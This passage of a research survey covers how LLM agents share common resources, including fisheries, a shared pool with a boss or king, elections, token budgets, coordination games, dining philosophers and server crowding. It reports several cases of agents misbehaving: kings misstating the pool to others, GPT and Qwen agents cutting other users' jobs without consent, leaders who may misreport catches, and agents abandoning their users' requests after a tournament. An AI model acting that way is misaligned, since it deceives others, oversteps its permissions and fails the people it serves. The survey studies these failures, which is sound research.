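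Without either kind of help, agents often proposed exile but rarely approved it. Proposals whose preview named the member to be removed passed 1.6 percent of the time, compared with 35.4 percent for catch caps. In a controlled test, the same removal law passed 8 percent of the time when the preview named someone who would leave at once, and 55 percent when the removal would come later. Voting was not the only obstacle. When one agent could enact laws alone, survival rose to 15 percent, but the improvement was not statistically significant.

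Caps and transfers change how much each agent gets, while exile changes who can use the lake. About two thirds of the laws that passed were caps, so these groups governed mostly by adjusting shares.

### One agent with the right to take what remains

In *Bosses, Kings, and the Commons*, Borah (2026) gives one agent more power than the rest. Four copies of a model share a pool of $120, and whatever they leave doubles after each round, up to $120. An agent earns 1 for every $3 it takes, and all four agents earn 0.75 each for every $3 left in the pool.

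With equal power, all four choose at once and can take up to $30 each. In the boss game, one agent has the same limit but chooses last, after seeing what the others took. In the king game, the last agent can take everything that remains. Borah ran each game five times per model, and the share of runs that lasted all 12 rounds was:

| Model | Equal agents | With a boss | With a king |
|---|---|---|---|
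| GPT-4o | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| GPT-5 | 100% | 100% | 0% |
| o3 | 100% | 40% | 40% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 100% | 40% | 0% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 100% | 0% | 0% |
| o4-mini | 40% | 0% | 0% |

The king's right changes shares and the order of access but not excludability, because the king can't stop the others from drawing on the pool first.

Greed alone doesn't explain the collapses. If the other three take nothing, a king that takes the whole $120 earns 40 once, while a king that leaves it earns 30 in every round, or 360 over the game. GPT-4o-mini kings took 96 percent of the remainder on average, and the pool lasted a single round. In surviving runs with GPT-4o and o3, the king took little until the last round and then took a large share, much as a selfish king that planned ahead would.

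Across models, pools collapsed sooner when the powerful agent took a larger share of the remainder. However, GPT-5 bosses and kings both took about 37 percent on average, yet only the groups with a boss survived, so the average take can't fully explain the collapses.

Borah also tested kings that could misstate the size of the pool to the other agents. Survival fell to 60 percent with GPT-4o and 20 percent with o3, and no group using any of the other four models survived.

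### Leaders who can only persuade

In *Evaluating Cooperation in LLM Social Groups through Elected Leadership*, Faulkner, Deshpande and colleagues (2026) added elections to a GovSim fishery. Candidates write a plan for the next harvest, the other agents vote, and the winner's plan guides the group. Every agent still decides privately how much to catch, so the election changes only the discussion and what agents know. The leader sees each agent's true catch and reports on it, truthfully or not.

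Elected leadership raised the group's welfare by 55.4 percent and its survival time by 128.6 percent. Talk alone also helped people harvesting a shared resource on a screen.

Part of the gain seen with elections may come from adding agents who aim to maximise the group's reward, rather than from the elections themselves. Faulkner and colleagues gave the candidates different values, from altruistic to competitive, while ordinary voters had neutral instructions. Voters most often chose candidates who aimed to maximise the group's reward.

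### Shared use without talk or rules

Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues tested agents without communication or rules. Four copies of the same model (GPT-5.4-mini, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite or Grok 4.3) drew electricity from a shared reserve, which they could divide in any amounts. Each agent was instructed to keep its own supply running. It could store energy, contribute some to the reserve or reduce part of its demand, but it couldn't see what the others contributed or withdrew.

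Only the reserve's refill rate varied. All three models preserved the reserve when the group's demand was no higher than the most it could replace per round. When demand was 10 or 20 percent above that limit, all three ran it down. At 20 percent, the reserve fell below its most productive level between rounds 5 and 7 on average, and the agents themselves later received worse service.

The researchers calculated that agents that cared only about their own service would have sustained the reserve if they gave each round 95 percent of the weight of the one before. The groups behaved as if they gave future rounds less weight than that. Like the kings that emptied the pool, the agents harmed their own future supply as well as everyone else's.

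Willis, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Collective Behaviour of Hundreds of LLM Agents*, tested groups of up to 256 agents. Three language models wrote strategies under either selfish or collective instructions, then turned them into code that played the games. In one game, agents harvested a renewable stock either with restraint or intensively. They were anonymous and knew only how many had cooperated in the previous round.

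The researchers then simulated users who copied whichever combination of model and instruction earned more. In larger groups, selfish instructions came to dominate and welfare fell. An intensive harvester earns twice as much per round as a restrained one. As in Harvest, it also bears less of the damage when the group is larger. Individual strategies did not learn from reward between games, but the copying had a similar effect to such learning across the population.

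### One agent for each user, or one for everyone

When people share a resource, each can send a separate agent, or one agent can act for them all. Paliskara, Namchittai and Lampinen (2026), in *Worse Together*, compared these arrangements in four settings:

- Researchers share a budget of tokens, the units of text that a model processes, which is too small for all their jobs.
- Programmers need their code changes tested and merged before a deadline.
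- Patients need urgent appointments at a clinic with a full calendar.
- A group places a joint food order or makes a joint booking, and one member has a special request.

In the first three settings, the group results for two Claude models, as a percentage of the best possible, were:

| Setting | Opus 5, one agent for all | Opus 5, separate agents | Sonnet 5, one agent for all | Sonnet 5, separate agents |
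|---|---|---|---|---|
| Token budget | 64 | 30 | 32 | 12 |
| Merge queue | 92 | 81 | 93 | 78 |
| Clinic | 84 | 71 | 74 | 65 |

In the fourth setting, a single agent honored the special request about twice as often as a team did.

The token budget has the largest gap in the table and is the easiest of these resources to split. But some jobs that need tokens are hard to split because their value comes in large stages. In one scenario, the jobs needed 288 million tokens and the budget was 100 million, so a group that gave every job an equal share could leave many unfinished. Paliskara and colleagues found that larger teams' lower scores were associated especially with spending on unfinished work.

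Many agents also did nothing, and the share of Sonnet 5 agents that ever acted fell from 66 to 10 percent as teams grew from four agents to sixteen. GPT and Qwen agents stopped or shrank other users' jobs without consent about four to seven times per run, while Opus 5 agents never did. Runs with such takeovers usually scored higher than other runs of the same scenario, so taking from one user sometimes helped the group.

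Messages did not reliably solve these problems. They helped with the token budget, where teams that couldn't communicate reached only 7 percent with Opus 5 and 2 percent with Sonnet 5. At the clinic, however, Opus 5 teams did better without direct messages (81.0 percent, against 69.5 percent with them), perhaps because they still had shared patient notes. In the joint orders and bookings, the agent that completed the purchase had nearly always been sent the special request, but when it committed, it had the message in view only 47 to 67 percent of the time.

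The remedies that worked differed by setting. A team leader told to rank jobs by value raised token-budget teams of four and eight above the single agent. At the clinic, stricter booking instructions raised separate agents to 95.3 percent with Opus 5 and 91.8 percent with Sonnet 5, although the single agent worked without those instructions. For joint purchases, the researchers reran failed attempts and blocked checkout until the agent had read its messages. With this change, 73 percent of the failed Opus 5 runs succeeded, compared with 46 percent when they were rerun without it.

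The leader and the priority rules changed which agents got which resources, while the checkout block changed only the information available to an agent. None of them made a resource easier to divide. Each also required someone with authority over the shared system, and separate users may not have such a person.

### Alternating in the Battle of the Sexes

In the Battle of the Sexes, two players earn something only if they choose the same option, but each prefers a different one. The obvious way to share is to alternate between their favorites.

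*Playing repeated games with large language models* (Akata, Schulz and colleagues, 2025) reports ten-round games in which two players scored only if they chose the same option. The player who preferred that option earned 10 points and the other earned 7. GPT-4 played against a program that alternated between the options. It chose its own favorite every time, so the two matched in only half the rounds and GPT-4 earned 50 points. It would have earned 85 by following the program's pattern. Changing the wording or the payoffs did not make it alternate.

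GPT-4 could recognise the pattern. When the researchers asked it to predict the program's next move, it was right from round 5 onward. When they told it to predict that move before choosing its own, it also began to alternate from round 5, and the match rate rose to 80 percent. In games against people, this prompt improved coordination and raised the human players' scores.

GPT-4 and the other models in that experiment are long out of date. In *FAIRGAME* (2025), Claude 3.5 Sonnet came close to perfect coordination over repeated rounds, while Llama 3.1 405B remained largely uncoordinated. But a pair can coordinate perfectly even if the same player gets its preferred outcome every time. *How a Cooperative-Override Circuit Suppresses Nash Play in Large Language Models* (2026) describes such cases, in which the measured distance from equilibrium is still zero. In that paper's experiment with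 an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, reasoning led the second player to insist on its own preference, and coordination got worse.

Several tests from 2026 measure matching rather than alternation:

- In *GT-HarmBench* (2026), models that couldn't communicate chose the same option in 47 percent of Battle of the Sexes scenarios, about what two coin tosses would achieve.
- *Do LLMs Beat Nash?* (2026) had copies of the same model play single rounds. Most did better than the Nash baseline in most two-player games, but open-weight models did worse in the Battle of the Sexes and in games that required different choices.
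- Affonso's coordination scores ranged from 0.62 to 0.85 across the 25 models.

Two agents need more than good prediction to share fairly. *Reasonably reasoning AI agents can avoid game-theoretic failures in zero-shot, provably* (2026) proves that, under certain conditions, agents that predict the next move and respond to it eventually reach an equilibrium of the single-round game. In the Battle of the Sexes, both alternation and monopoly produce such an equilibrium in every round. GPT-4 learned to alternate with a partner that was already alternating, but prediction alone would not determine which pattern two such agents start.

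### When every agent makes the same choice

Identical agents also struggle when they need to make different choices. *DPBench* (Hasan and BusiReddyGari, 2026) tests this with the dining philosophers, a classic computer science problem. Five agents sit around a table with one fork between each pair of neighbors, and each needs both adjacent forks to eat. If all five pick up the fork on their left at the same time, nobody can eat.

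When the agents acted simultaneously without talking, the share of games that deadlocked ranged from 25 percent (GPT-5.2) to 90 percent (Gemini 2.5 Flash), compared with 13 percent for agents that moved at random. One round of messages before each move hardly helped Gemini, but with three rounds it had no deadlocks in 20 games. A rule that told even-numbered agents to reach right first and odd-numbered agents to reach left first had the same effect. The rule changed only the order in which agents claimed the forks, which remained indivisible.

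Newer models still crowd together. In *Groups of AI agents underuse resources despite shared evidence of increased capacity*, Ezaki, Imura and Nishinari (November 2026) had agents send jobs to two servers. In one test, nine agents had a last chance to finish. Server A had six places and server B had two, so eight jobs could succeed. A status report still listed A as down, but the agents also saw a record of a recent success there.

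Given that record and an explanation of how A could recover, all nine Claude Haiku 5.5 agents chose A in all 24 trials. Six jobs finished in each trial, and B went unused. Each agent had a two-thirds chance of a place at A and would have been certain of one at B, so even a selfish agent should have switched if it expected the others to choose A. But the shared record showed which server worked, not which agents should use it, and all nine reasoned alike from the same information.

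Ezaki and colleagues then gave the agents numbers without saying what they were for. With GPT-6.1 Sol and Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite, groups whose members had different numbers spread out across the servers and finished more jobs than groups whose members shared one number, although the overall share of agents choosing each server barely changed. The numbers served the same purpose as the light at the charging point.

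None of these experiments varies divisibility. A direct test could keep the same models and servers and change only what happens when nine jobs arrive for six places. In one version the server would reject three jobs, and in the other it would do part of each job and pay for that part.

Agents that can talk may also find their own way to decide who gets an indivisible resource. *patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems*, a post about an Anthropic report from August 2026, describes several copies of Claude Mythos 5 with conflicting goals for one codebase. They proposed a tournament to see whose application performed best, and the losers handed the codebase to the winner. The agreement held without anyone enforcing it, but the losing agents had to abandon what their own users had asked for.
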